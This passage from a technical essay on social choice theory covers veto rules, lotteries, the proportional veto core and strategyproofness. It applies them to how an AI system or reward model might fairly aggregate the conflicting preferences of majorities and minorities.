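Without lotteries, the best guarantee comes from giving each person d veto tokens, where d is (m − 1)/n rounded down for m alternatives and n people. Each token removes one alternative.

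1. The n people hold nd tokens between them. This is at most m − 1, so at least one alternative always survives.
2. A person who removes their d worst alternatives is sure to get rank d + 1 or better, whatever the others remove.
3. No rule can promise more. Since n × (d + 1) is at least m, there is a profile in which every alternative is among the d + 1 worst for at least one person. Whatever the group chooses, somebody gets rank d + 1 or lower.

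Three people choosing among six alternatives get one token each, and each can secure rank 2, counting up from their worst alternative. With seven alternatives, they get two tokens each and can secure rank 3. The group may use any rule to choose among the surviving alternatives.

If there are at least as many people as alternatives, d is zero. Each alternative may then be somebody's worst, so no rule can guarantee everyone anything better than rank 1. The 100 people choosing among three policies on medicines are in this situation. If only two people shared the assistant, one from each side, each would have one token. The person who wants full answers would remove B and the other would remove A, leaving C, which is worth 0.8 to both.

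### Three people and six alternatives

Choosing by lottery allows better guarantees. Each guarantee is a list of probabilities, one for each rank, starting with the worst. One guarantee *dominates* another if its total probability on the k worst ranks is never higher, for any k, and is lower for at least one k. Nobody would prefer the dominated guarantee, whatever their utilities. A guarantee is *maximal* if no rule can provide one that dominates it.

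Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider three people and six alternatives. The simplest method is to ignore everyone's preferences and draw one of the six at random. This *uniform lottery* guarantees (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6).

Vetoes protect you differently, by letting you remove your worst alternative. If each person has one veto token and the group then picks any surviving alternative, the guarantee is (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0), because the group may pick your second-worst. A uniform random draw from the survivors gives a better guarantee. The worst the other two people can do is remove your two best alternatives, which leaves ranks 2, 3 and 4 and a guarantee of (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0). If two people remove the same alternative, more alternatives survive and you do at least as well.

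A *random dictator* rule draws one person and adopts that person's favourite. The other two people can both name your worst alternative, so the rule guarantees you only (2/3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/3). Bogomolnaia and colleagues correct this rule. If all three people name the same alternative, the group chooses it. If they name three different ones, each has a one-third chance. If only two people agree, the group draws uniformly from the two named alternatives and an arbitrary third. The other two can now give your worst alternative at most a one-third chance. In the worst case, your second-worst alternative also has a one-third chance, so the guarantee becomes (1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0, 1/3).

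But the correction also lowers the probability that two people who sincerely share a favourite will get it, from two-thirds to one-third, because the rule cannot distinguish them from two people trying to harm the third person.

All three guarantees are maximal. For the vetoes and the corrected random dictator, the proof needs only one profile each. Call the alternatives P, Q, R, X, Y and Z, and list them from worst to best:

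| Person | Profile for the random dictator | Profile for the vetoes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P, Q, X, Y, Z, R | P, X, Y, Z, Q, R |
| 2 | Q, R, Y, Z, X, P | Q, Y, Z, X, R, P |
| 3 | R, P, Z, X, Y, Q | R, Z, X, Y, P, Q |

A guarantee that dominated the corrected random dictator's would have to give everyone their favourite with probability at least one-third. In the random dictator profile, the favourites are R, P and Q, so each must have probability exactly one-third. Everyone then gets their worst, second-worst and best alternatives with equal probability, which the rule already guarantees.

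In the veto profile, a guarantee that dominated the veto rule's guarantee could not give anyone their worst alternative, which rules out P, Q and R. It also could not give anyone their second-worst alternative with a probability above one-third. Each of the remaining alternatives, X, Y and Z, is somebody's second-worst, so each must have a probability of exactly one-third. Again, everyone gets exactly what the rule already guaranteed.

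No guarantee can dominate the uniform lottery. When two people have opposite rankings, one person's three best alternatives are the other's three worst, so raising one person's chance of a top-three alternative also raises the other's chance of a bottom-three alternative. A guarantee must hold for both people, so it cannot give the three best ranks more probability than the three worst. The same is true of the single best and worst ranks, the two best and two worst, and so on. The uniform lottery makes these probabilities equal, and a guarantee that dominated it would have to give the best ranks more probability than the worst in at least one of these comparisons.

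Which guarantee a person would choose depends on their utilities. The table shows the guaranteed expected utility for three people with different values for the six ranks:

| Utilities, from worst to best | Uniform lottery | Vetoes, then a draw | Corrected random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9, 0.95, 1 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 1 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

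Vetoes are best for someone who mainly wants to avoid one terrible outcome. Bogomolnaia and colleagues recommend them for decisions such as lifetime appointments and costly infrastructure. The random dictator suits people who care mostly about getting their favourite outcome. It is also easier to accept when the group can treat the probabilities as shares of time, as when two Roman consuls alternated in power. The uniform lottery is a useful fallback that reveals nothing about anyone's preferences.

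Mixing the procedures can make everyone's guarantee worse. If the group tosses a coin to decide between the vetoes and the corrected random dictator, the guarantee is (1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6, 0, 1/6), which the uniform lottery dominates. Mixing the uniform lottery with either of the other two procedures produces a maximal guarantee. For three people and six alternatives, the only maximal guarantees are these mixtures and the original three.

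### When there are at least as many people as alternatives

Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that when there are enough people (n is at least m), the uniform lottery is the only maximal guarantee, and it dominates every other guarantee.

In the Condorcet cycle over accuracy, speed and warmth, each quality is one person's favourite and another person's worst. Whatever lottery the group uses, at least one quality has a probability of one-third or less, so no rule can guarantee everyone more than a one-third chance of their favourite. At least one quality also has a probability of one-third or more, so any guarantee must allow for at least a one-third chance of getting the worst. The uniform lottery gives the best guarantee within these two limits. Adding more people does not help, because the guarantee would still have to hold for these three.

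In the running example, a uniform draw among A, B and C gives each of the 100 people an expected utility of (1 + 0.8 + 0)/3, or 0.6. This is more than the 49 people in the minority get from a majority vote, but less than the 0.8 that C would give everyone.

C is a good choice for this profile, but a guarantee must hold for every profile, including those where every policy is somebody's worst. So no rule can guarantee a good compromise in advance. Once people have stated their preferences, though, a rule may do much better than its guarantee.

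*On guarantees, vetoes, and random dictators*, the 2023 published version of Bogomolnaia and colleagues' paper, describes a simple way to get both. The group uses any voting or bargaining procedure to propose an outcome, and then any person may reject it and force a uniform draw. If the proposal is A, any of the 49 would force the draw, because it is worth 0.6 to them and A is worth nothing. The draw is also worth only 0.6 to each of the 51, so if they foresee the rejection, they do better to propose C, which nobody has a reason to reject.

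The 51 could keep a small advantage by proposing a lottery that picks A with slightly less than 25% probability and C otherwise. This would give the 49 just over 0.6 each and the 51 almost 0.85 each. The guarantee limits the majority's advantage but does not make the two sides equal.

Giving every individual this right is risky in a large group. Suppose one more person joins and values B at 1, A at 0.5 and C at 0. If the proposal is C, this person gains 0.5 by forcing the draw, while each of the other 100 people loses 0.2, for a total loss of 20. Bogomolnaia and colleagues say their approach is for small committees and direct bargaining, and "emphatically not" for political elections.

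An AI system may have far more possible responses than there are people in the group, so people would still get veto tokens, but these protect them only against their very worst alternatives. If 100 people choose among 1,000 responses, each gets nine tokens. The other 99 people can remove a person's best 891 responses, so a uniform draw among the survivors guarantees that person only an equal chance of each rank from 10 to 109, where rank 1 is their worst response. A uniform draw from all 1,000 guarantees an average rank of about 500. The vetoes are better only for someone who finds a few responses disastrous and has no strong preference among the rest.

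### Why Condorcet and Borda rules fail this test

With three or more people, standard voting rules let the others impose any one person's worst alternative on them. Suppose three people choose among six alternatives, and two of them want to harm the third, so both rank the third person's worst alternative first. It then beats every other alternative by two votes to one, so any rule that elects a Condorcet winner must choose it. A maximal lottery also chooses it with 100% probability. So although maximal lotteries have a strong guarantee for average utility, they don't guarantee any one person anything better than their worst alternative.

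Under Borda's rule, the two opponents give the same alternative five points each, for a total of ten. If they rank the other five in opposite orders, each of those gets a combined four points from them. The third person can add at most five, so no rival can get more than nine, and the opponents' alternative wins however the third person votes.

Kondratev and Nesterov (2018), in *Measuring Majority Power and Veto Power of Voting Rules*, calculate how large a group must be to block the alternative that all its members like least. With six alternatives, the group needs more than half the votes under Borda's rule or instant runoff, and more than five-sixths under plurality. When three people vote, one person alone cannot block any alternative under these rules.

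Kondratev and Nesterov nevertheless count Borda's rule among the best for protecting minorities, because a majority that shares a favourite does not always get it. This happened in the running example when three of the 49 moved C to the top of their rankings. But the protection depends on how the majority ranks the other alternatives, so a majority can remove it by arranging its ballots, as the two opponents show.

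It does not even take hostility to leave people with nothing, since both rules choose A in the running example when everyone votes honestly.

### Is worst-case reasoning too cautious?

One objection is that other people rarely conspire to harm one person, and a rule designed for that possibility may miss good compromises in more ordinary disagreements.

Bogomolnaia and colleagues reply that a guarantee doesn't assume that anyone will behave this way. People need not use their safe strategy, but they won't settle for less than it offers. Everyone therefore gets at least their guarantee in any *Nash equilibrium*, where nobody could gain by changing only their own behaviour. The safe strategy is most useful to someone who knows little about the others or keeps meeting different people under the same rule.

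Some evidence also suggests that vetoes work well when people behave strategically. *Voting by simultaneous vetoes* (Kirneva and Núñez, 2021) studies rules under which everyone submits a list of vetoes at the same time and a lottery picks the winner from the remaining options. It shows that every Nash equilibrium is coalition-proof, meaning roughly that no group can gain by jointly changing its vetoes in a way its own members would stick to. This prevents the coordination failures common in ordinary voting.

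Economists disagree more generally about whether to design rules for the worst case. The traditional alternative is to assume probabilities for what people want and know, then choose the rule that does best on average. Carroll (2018), in *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, illustrates the danger of this approach with a two-bidder auction. Half the time the bidders value the object equally, and otherwise their values are independent. The winner pays their full bid, and both bidders must accept a side bet in which each receives 1 if the two bids are identical and pays 1 if they differ. An honest bidder breaks even on the bet on average, while anyone who bids less than their true value is certain to lose it. In theory, the seller gets the full value of the object, but only if everyone's beliefs about the probabilities are exactly right.

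In *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, Brooks and Du (2025) argue that focusing on the hardest cases tends to produce simpler rules that work in more settings. They also discuss a criticism, associated with the economist Tilman Börgers, that a designer could use a richer rule that adapts to the situation. They doubt that people could play a game that complicated in the way its designer intended.

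Caution can leave voters worse off too. *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules* (Börgers and Smith, 2014) shows that a designer can improve on random dictatorship for voters by using rules under which their behaviour may depend on their beliefs about each other. In the running example, a random dictator gives nobody an expected utility above 0.51, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

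Rules with the same guarantee can produce different results, which is a good reason not to choose a rule only for its guarantee. A blind draw has the same guarantee as a vote followed by the right to force a draw, but in the running example the vote can lead to C, while the blind draw gives everyone only 0.6. A group can instead set a minimum guarantee and then choose, from the rules that meet it, the one that should work best for the preferences the group expects.

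Vetoes can also be too cautious. Suppose three people choose among four alternatives and have one token each. Everyone values their worst alternative at 0, their second-worst at 0.05, and the others at 0.9 and 1. If they all have different worst alternatives but the same second-worst, the vetoes remove everything except the alternative worth 0.05 to all three. Each removed alternative could have been worth 0.9 to one person and 1 to another. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, describe a similar failure, in which a veto rule for groups selects an option nobody approves of even though almost everyone approves of almost all the options. Under the rule they propose, people cannot help block an option they find acceptable.

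But vetoes do not always lower average welfare. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (2026) combines them with a maximal lottery to reduce a form of distortion. When many people agree that certain alternatives are poor, their vetoes together remove those alternatives. In the example with four alternatives, the vetoes do harm because people disagree about what is worst.

Ball and Kattwinkel (2024), in *Robust Robustness*, show that many rules designed for the worst case lose their guarantees if the true situation is slightly outside the set the designer considered. This is less of a problem for the guarantees of Bogomolnaia and colleagues, which cover every possible profile, but they take the list of alternatives as given, and near-duplicates can make them almost worthless. If a developer adds ten paraphrases of policy A to the running example, a uniform draw picks some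 version of A with probability 11/13, and each of the 49 can secure only 0.14 instead of 0.6. Veto tokens have the same weakness, since a person with one token cannot remove two versions of a policy they hate. People also need some control over which alternatives go on the list for the guarantee to protect them.

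## What can a minority be guaranteed in a single decision?

When 100 people choose among three policies, no individual can veto a policy alone. But if 49 of them rank policy A last, they are almost half of the population, so it seems fair that together they can remove one of the three policies. In 1981 the economist Hervé Moulin proposed a rule that gives every group veto power in proportion to its size.

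### The proportional veto core

Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, set out the rule exactly. With n people and m alternatives, a group T with |T| members can veto

v(T) = ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1

alternatives, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The group *blocks* an alternative x if all its members prefer every alternative in some set S to x, and the group has enough vetoes to remove everything outside S. This is the case exactly when

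|T|/n + |S|/m > 1.

The *proportional veto core* contains the alternatives that no group can block.

In the running example, the 49 prefer both B and C to A. Their share of the people (0.49) and the share of B and C among the policies (0.67) add up to 1.16, so they block A. The 51 block B in the same way, with a sum of 1.18. Neither group can block C. The 51 prefer only A to C, which gives a sum of 0.84, and the 49 prefer only B to C, which gives 0.82. Both sums are less than 1, so C is the only policy left.

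A group needs more than a third of the people to veto one policy out of three. If the majority had 67 members, the other 33 could veto nothing, while the 67 could veto B and C, leaving A. If the split were 66 to 34, C would still be the only policy left.

To see why the core is never empty, consider a procedure called *veto by consumption*, which Ianovski and Kondratev introduced:

1. Every alternative starts with a size of 1. Everyone eats their worst remaining alternative, at a speed of 1, and moves on to the next worst when it is gone. After a time of m/n, nothing is left.
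2. Let x be the alternative that lasts longest, and suppose a group T could block it with a set S. While x remains, the members of T eat only alternatives that they like no better than x, so they never touch S.
3. Since x lasts until the end, they eat |T| × m/n in total. But the alternatives outside S have a total size of m − |S|, which is less than |T| × m/n if T can block x. This is a contradiction, so no group can block x.

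In the running example, the 51 start with B and the 49 with A. B disappears first, and the 51 eat about 4% of C before A is gone too. All 100 people then finish C, which wins.

The whole core can be computed without checking every possible group, of which 100 people can form about 10³⁰. An equivalent test gives each person 1/n of the total veto power. An alternative x is in the core exactly if people can spread all this power over alternatives they like no better than x, so that every alternative receives 1/m. A fails because the 49 people who like it least would have to put all their power on it, giving it 0.49 when it can take only 0.33. Ianovski and Kondratev treat the test as a problem of sending as much flow as possible through a network, which a computer can solve quickly for each alternative.

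Moulin also proved that no stronger protection is possible if everyone is treated equally. If a group's veto power depends only on its size and some alternative always survives, then everything in the proportional veto core survives. But when many people choose among a few alternatives and all rankings are equally likely, the core contains half of the alternatives on average, so they still need another rule to pick one.

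The core also doesn't reflect how good a compromise is, so C would be the only policy left even if it were worth just 0.01 to everyone. Minority protection suits some decisions better than others. In an example from Ianovski and Kondratev, 60 of 100 people rank three options a, b, c and the other 40 rank them b, c, a. The core contains only b. This is sensible if the options are meeting times or terms for ending an armed conflict, but if they are presidential candidates, b would face constant opposition from 60% of the public.

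### When the alternatives are generated text

Counting alternatives makes sense only if the list is reasonable. Suppose a developer adds ten paraphrases of A to the running example. The 49 and the 51 can now each veto six of the 13 alternatives. That is enough for the 51 to remove both B and C, but not for the 49 to remove all eleven versions of A. Only versions of A can remain in the core, even though nobody's preferences among the policies have changed.

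With language models, the list has no natural end. A well-known example is the *Habermas machine*, the deliberation system whose data Nasipuri and colleagues used to test reward models. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues presented it in the journal *Science* in 2024. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe how it works:

1. The members of a group write down their opinions on a question.
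2. A language model trained for the task turns these opinions into 16 draft statements for the whole group. Another model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the Schulze method, a voting rule that always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, picks the best draft.
3. The system produces four winning drafts in this way, from 64 drafts in total.
4. The members themselves rank the four, and the Schulze method picks the group's statement.

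Tessler and colleagues tested the system in a citizens' assembly, where a representative group of citizens discusses policy. Members' views moved towards a common position and became less polarised. To check whether the system ignored minorities, the researchers divided each group by whether members initially agreed or disagreed with a position. They then represented every opinion and the winning statement as points in a space of meanings, and estimated how much each opinion contributed to the winning statement. By this estimate, the minority's opinions had a noticeable weight.

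Chooi and colleagues object that this is an average over the experiments, so it guarantees nothing to the minority in any particular group. If A, B and C were the candidate statements in the running example, the Schulze method would pick A.

They propose the proportional veto core instead, with one change. Instead of counting alternatives, they start with a probability distribution D over statements, such as the output of a language model for a given prompt. A group T blocks a statement x if all its members prefer every statement in some set S to x and

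|T|/n + D(S) > 1 + ε,

where D(S) is the probability that a statement drawn from D belongs to S. The number ε is a tolerance. Without it, the core may be empty when there are infinitely many statements. For example, if everyone always prefers a later statement in an endless list to an earlier one, all the people together block every statement.

The *critical ε* of a statement is the smallest tolerance at which nobody can block it, so lower values mean more common ground. If D gives each policy in the running example a probability of one-third, the critical ε is 0 for C, 0.157 for A and 0.177 for B. Nobody could therefore block A at a tolerance of 0.16.

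The distribution does not make duplicates harmless. If a model writes some version of A 11 times out of 13, the 49 are as powerless as before. Chooi and colleagues think frequency should matter. In their example, a model writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and an insult to a minority 1% of the time. If a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze method picks it, because 99 interchangeable summaries count for no more than one. Under their rule, a small minority can block the insult because the model rarely produces it.

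Whoever chooses D therefore decides how much power each group has. Chooi and colleagues say that voters should find D broadly acceptable. They suggest using a model without political fine-tuning, or drawing a random person and asking a model to write from that person's point of view. The second method could fail the minority in the running example. If each person's statement describes their favourite policy, D gives A 51%, B 49% and C nothing. With a tolerance of zero, the 51 can then block C, and A is the only policy left. Chooi and colleagues also suggest making a statement's probability proportional to people's total utility for it. C is then the only policy left, but calculating D requires people's utilities, which are difficult to collect and compare.

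### Finding common ground by sampling

Nobody can read every statement a model might write, so Chooi and colleagues look for a statement in the core by sampling. They draw a large number of statements from D. Then they repeatedly pick a random person, ask for that person's least favourite among the remaining statements, and remove it. The last statement left is the result.

Each removal is a veto, so the result is in the core for the sampled people and statements, for much the same reason as with veto by consumption. The harder part of the proof shows that the result is probably also in the core for the whole population and all of D, up to the tolerance ε. For each sampled statement that some group can block, the sample only has to accurately represent one such group and the set of statements its members prefer, rather than every possible group.

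The required sample size does not depend on the number of people, but it grows roughly as 1/ε². For a tolerance of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 10,800 statements. The first person would have to pick the worst of these. If people only compare two statements at a time, the whole procedure takes about 58 million comparisons. A real system would have to predict most of these answers, as the Habermas machine does for its drafts.

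Producing a suitable statement is much easier than recognising it. The core with tolerance ε always has a probability of at least ε under D, so when ε is 0.1, 30 draws contain a statement from it with 95% probability. But suppose half the people prefer one statement, half prefer another, and the model writes one of them slightly more often. Only the more frequent statement may belong to the core, and identifying it is like working out which way a slightly biased coin leans. Chooi and colleagues use this example to prove that no method can work with substantially fewer draws than theirs. The Habermas machine's 16 drafts are few by this standard. With 95% probability they contain a statement with a critical ε of at most 0.19, but in the running example even A meets that condition.

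Chooi and colleagues tested several rules on six political topics. For each test, they used a language model to play 100 people with different backgrounds, write a statement for each and rank all 100 statements. Every rule saw only 20 people and 20 statements, and the researchers then calculated the critical ε of its choice for the full set:

| Rule | Critical ε for abortion | Average over six topics |
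|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| A random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |

With 20 statements, veto by consumption did far better than the worst-case bound suggests. But the Schulze method also came close to the core on average, so the case for replacing it depends on groups as evenly split as the one in the running example. Among the familiar rules, the Borda rule came closest to the core, both here and on real election data.

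The researchers also asked a language model to write a common-ground statement. This worked well for mixed groups. But when all the voters were conservatives, the model's statements on abortion had an average critical ε of 0.23 if it saw only the 20 statements, and 0.11 if it saw descriptions of the voters instead. A random statement scored 0.18, and the statement chosen by veto by consumption scored 0.001. A developer who lets a model write the compromise may therefore get one that suits the general public better than the group it is meant for. A language model also played the voters, so the experiments do not show how real people would react to these statements.

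### What protection costs the majority

In *k-ApprovalVeto*, Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025) study how much total welfare a group may lose by protecting minorities. They model people and alternatives as points in a space. People rank nearer alternatives higher and are worse off the farther they are from the chosen one. The rule uses only the rankings. Its *metric distortion* is the largest possible ratio between people's total distance from its choice and their total distance from the best alternative, the one that minimizes that total. We cannot compare this ratio directly with the earlier ratios of utilities. No rule without lotteries can guarantee a metric distortion below 3.

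Under *k-ApprovalVeto*, each person first gives a point to each of their k favourite alternatives. Everyone then casts k vetoes, one after another. Each veto removes a point from the person's worst remaining alternative. If that alternative has no points left, it drops out and the veto passes to the next worst. Any alternative that survives all the vetoes wins.

In the running example with k = 1, A starts with 51 points, B with 49 and C with none. The 49 voters' vetoes reduce A to two points. The 51 voters use 49 of their vetoes to remove all of B's points, and B and C drop out. The 51 voters' last two vetoes reduce A to zero without eliminating it, so A wins. With k = 2, C starts with 100 points and each voter has two vetoes. A and B both drop out, and C wins. C also wins with k = 3, when the possible winners are exactly the members of the proportional veto core.

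A higher k lets smaller groups protect themselves but raises the worst-case cost. With ten alternatives, the figures are:

| k | Minority that can always block an alternative its members all rank last | Metric distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 1/2 | 3 |
| 2 | more than 1/3 | 5 |
| 4 | more than 1/5 | 9 |
| 9 or 10 | more than 1/10 | 19 |

The cost rises because protecting small groups can require choosing an alternative that few people prefer to the best one. If a share p of people prefer y to z, y's total cost can be up to 2/p − 1 times z's, or 19 times when p = 1/10.

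Protecting a minority as large as the 49 only slightly weakens the worst-case guarantee on total distance. Since 49 people prefer C to A, C's total distance is at most 3.08 times A's. It reaches that ratio if the 51 are at A, C is at a distance of 2 from them, and the 49 are halfway between, which gives totals of 49 for A and 151 for C. But 51 people prefer A to C, so A's total distance can also be as much as 2.92 times C's. The rankings alone therefore give hardly any reason to prefer A.

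Kizilkaya and Kempe do not know whether another rule could provide the same protection at a lower cost. They also note that their measure of protection assumes that all members of a minority rank the same alternatives at the bottom, which real minorities rarely do. A higher k does not improve the guarantee on the cost to the worst-off person. For every k, that cost is at most three times the lowest possible, and any alternative meets this bound if no other alternative is better for everyone.

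*Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) offers a more gradual choice. In the test with veto power, every alternative had to receive an equal share, 1/m. If each alternative's share is instead its share of first places, the test gives the winners of k-ApprovalVeto with k = 1. Rossi mixes the two, with weight λ on equal shares and 1 − λ on first-place shares. In the running example, A wins until λ reaches about 0.113, and C wins above that. At that value of λ, the metric distortion is still only between 3.08 and 3.16.

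A small enough λ does not make the worst case worse, and it can still help, because first places alone sometimes produce ties that include an alternative everyone likes less than another. Suppose one person ranks four alternatives 1, 2, 3, 4, and another ranks them 4, 2, 3, 1. With first places alone, all four tie, although both people prefer 2 to 3. With a tiny λ, their shared second choice wins. But with 100 people and three policies, Rossi's proof that the worst case does not get worse requires λ to be below 0.015, which is far too small to help the 49.

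Another rule gives each position on a ballot half as many points as the one above it and makes an alternative's share proportional to its points. C wins under this rule too, and the distortion stays below 5 however many alternatives there are. But when there are many, only minorities of more than about a third can be sure of blocking their worst alternative.

The conflict between majority and minority may also be milder in typical cases than in the worst case. Rossi simulated 500 elections with 40 candidates and 400 voters in four separate clusters. As λ increased, candidates near the centre won more often and the average distortion fell. In these simulations, more equal shares helped voters as a whole, even though they raised the theoretical maximum distortion.

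### A ballot that makes compromise worthwhile

In 2007 Jobst Heitzig asked the election-methods mailing list which voting method would choose a compromise like C even if everyone voted strategically. According to Heitzig and Simmons, it soon became obvious that no deterministic method would do so. Veto rules are an exception when the list of alternatives is short and fixed, since the 49 can always remove A. But the 51 can defeat a veto rule by adding paraphrases of A. A random dictator does not have this weakness, because the chance of drawing someone who wants A stays at 51% however many versions of A there are.

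Heitzig and Simmons built on this in a method they published in 2012. Each person names a compromise and a favourite. If everyone names the same compromise, it wins. Otherwise the group draws one ballot at random, and the favourite on that ballot wins.

In the running example, the draw gives A a 51% chance and B a 49% chance, so it is worth 0.51 to each of the 51 people in the majority and 0.49 to each of the 49 in the minority. C is worth 0.8 to everyone. If the others all name C, anyone who names something else loses about 0.3, so nobody has a reason to. The majority accepts C because it can no longer impose A, and the minority does not have to rely on favours in later decisions.

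Unlike the veto core, this method takes account of how good the compromise is. C has to be worth more to each person than the draw, which in the running example means more than 0.51. The larger the majority, the better C has to be. With 90 people on one side, the draw is worth 0.9 to each of them, so they would reject a compromise worth 0.8. The other ten would then have a 10% chance of getting B.

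The main weakness is that everyone must agree. If C were worth only 0.4 to one of the 49, that person could gain 0.09 by refusing to name it, while everyone else would lose about 0.3. People may also fail to name the same option when there are several good compromises. Heitzig and Simmons address this second problem with a version in which people also rate the options. The group picks one ballot at random, and the compromise named on it wins if everyone rates it at least as highly as the draw between favourites. People can then name different compromises, but a single person can still block any of them.

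### Proportional consensus

The two methods in Heitzig and Simmons's 2020 paper also work when only part of the group agrees. Suppose three factions make up 55%, 25% and 20% of the voters, and each has a favourite that the others dislike. The first two factions like a fourth option almost as much as their favourites, but the third does not. Under a random dictator, the first two factions might never get this option. Both new methods would give it a probability of 80%, the combined share of the first two factions, and give the third faction's favourite the remaining 20%.

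One of the methods, the *Nash Lottery*, uses people's ratings of the options to choose the lottery with the largest Nash product, treating a rating of zero as the fallback. As in the earlier bargaining calculations, it picks C with certainty in the running example. Heitzig and Simmons object that voters cannot easily check the result, that improving one option's rating can raise another option's chances, and that the method often randomizes more than it needs to.

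They designed *MaxParC*, short for Maximal Partial Consensus, to avoid these problems. A rating of 10 for C means "I will approve C if fewer than 10% of voters do not". The group sorts the ballots by their rating of C, from lowest to highest, and finds the first ballot whose rating is higher than the percentage of ballots before it. That ballot and all later ones count as approvals of C. After doing this for every option, the group draws one ballot at random. Of the options approved on that ballot, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

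If all 100 people in the running example rate C at 10, they all approve it and it wins for certain. If one person rates it at 0 instead, the other 99 still approve it, and C wins with 99% probability instead of the whole group falling back on a draw between A and B. If ten people rate it at 0, the other 90 withdraw their approval, so nobody gives up their favourite for a compromise with too little support.

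This tolerance gives each of the 51 a small incentive to refuse. A member who refuses alone has a 1% chance of getting A and otherwise still gets C, which raises their expected utility from 0.8 to 0.802. If everyone rates C at 1, this incentive disappears because a single refusal would end the agreement, but the agreement is then as fragile as it was under the 2012 ballot.

Heitzig and Simmons compared ten voting methods in over 2.5 million simulated decisions. They varied the number of options, the distribution of preferences and the voters' behaviour, which ranged from lazy to strategic. Satisfaction is 0% for a voter's least preferred option and 100% for their favourite:

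| Methods | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Plurality, approval, range and instant-runoff voting | about 67% |
| A simple Condorcet method, the Nash Lottery and MaxParC | 61% |
| Random dictator and the two consensus ballots from 2012 | 57% |

A majority of the simulated voters typically preferred the results of the majoritarian methods. Switching to MaxParC would lower average welfare, but only by a small amount compared with the inequality those methods caused. Under range voting, which elects the option with the highest total rating, the utility gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter was usually at least seven times the average utility lost by switching. The 2012 ballots did no better on average than a random dictator, probably because a compromise that suits everyone is rare when preferences are drawn at random.

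Many people will object to letting chance decide. Heitzig and Simmons reply that important decisions already have uncertain consequences, and that lotteries are an accepted way to allocate school places. Their methods are also less random than a simple draw. By a standard measure, MaxParC produced about 60% as much randomness as a random dictator, and its most likely winner had an average probability of 65%.

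The objection is weakest when a good compromise exists, because the draw is then only a threat, and stronger when the compromise is poor and the group decides only once. If c is 0.4, the group will reject C under the 2012 ballot and draw A or B, whereas the veto core would select C, which gives everyone 0.4 for certain. All 100 people would prefer the draw beforehand, but afterwards about half would have been better off with C.

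## Can a single decision reward honest answers?

An aggregation rule can only use the preferences that people report, and many rules give people a reason to misreport them. A rule is *strategyproof* if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Borda's rule, which reward models approximate, is not strategyproof.

### Manipulating Borda's rule

Suppose the 51 and the 49 each coordinate their ballots. The table lists each group's ranking and the resulting Borda points:

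| The 51 report | The 49 report | A | C | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, B (honest) | B, C, A (honest) | 102 | 100 | 98 | A |
| A, C, B (honest) | C, B, A | 102 | 149 | 49 | C |
| A, B, C | C, B, A | 102 | 98 | 100 | A |
| A, B, C | B, C, A (honest) | 102 | 49 | 149 | B |

If everyone is honest, A wins. If the 49 pretend that C is their favourite, C wins and their utility rises from 0 to 0.8. The 51 can respond by ranking C last, which makes A win again. But then the 49 do best to return to their honest ballots, which makes B win unless the 51 become honest again too. Neither group has a safe ballot, because the 51 can elect A if they know how the 49 will vote, and the 49 can prevent A from winning if they know how the 51 will vote.

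In RLHF, each of these lies takes only one false answer per person. When comparing B with C, the 49 claim to prefer C, and the 51 claim to prefer B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warned of this incentive when they linked reward models to Borda's rule.

One person can also gain by acting alone. If two of the 49 sincerely prefer C to B, A and C tie at 102 points, and any one of the other 47 can make C win by ranking it first.

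### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that almost every voting rule has this problem. If a rule always picks a single winner and at least three alternatives can win, it is strategyproof only if it is a dictatorship. The proof turns such a rule into one that Arrow's theorem covers:

1. Suppose one person changes their ballot and the winner changes from x to y. The old ballot must rank x above y, or someone with those preferences would gain by submitting the new one. For the same reason, the new ballot must rank y above x. The winner can therefore change from x to y only if somebody moves y above x.
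2. To compare x and y for the group, move both to the top of every ballot without changing their order, and see which one wins. By the first step, the result depends only on how people rank x against y, which is Arrow's independence condition.
3. These comparisons produce a complete and transitive ranking that respects unanimity. By Arrow's theorem, it has a dictator, and that person's favourite always wins.

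With only two alternatives, majority voting is strategyproof. If the group had to choose between A and B, nobody could gain by voting for the policy they like less.

### What lotteries allow

*Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (Gibbard, 1977) extended the result to rules that turn rankings into lotteries. Such a rule is strategyproof if no one can raise their expected utility by lying, whatever utilities underlie their ranking. Every strategyproof rule of this kind is a random mixture of *unilateral* rules, under which only one person's ballot matters, and *duple* rules, under which only two fixed alternatives can win.

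The proof starts with one person swapping two neighbouring alternatives, x and y, on their ballot. The swap may only move probability between x and y. If it also changed the total chance of the alternatives ranked above them, for example, a person who cared only about getting one of those would sometimes gain by lying. If a second person swaps a different pair, the probability of at least one of x and y stays the same, so the second swap cannot affect how much probability the first one moves. The effect of a swap therefore depends only on that person's own ballot and on how the others rank x against y. Gibbard separates these two influences into unilateral and duple rules.

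The simplest strategyproof lotteries draw one person's ballot and choose from it with fixed probabilities. A ballot matters only if the group draws it, and then an honest ranking serves its owner best. In the running example, three such rules give:

| What the group does with the drawn ballot | A | C | B | Average utility | Chance of A if all 100 people rank A first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
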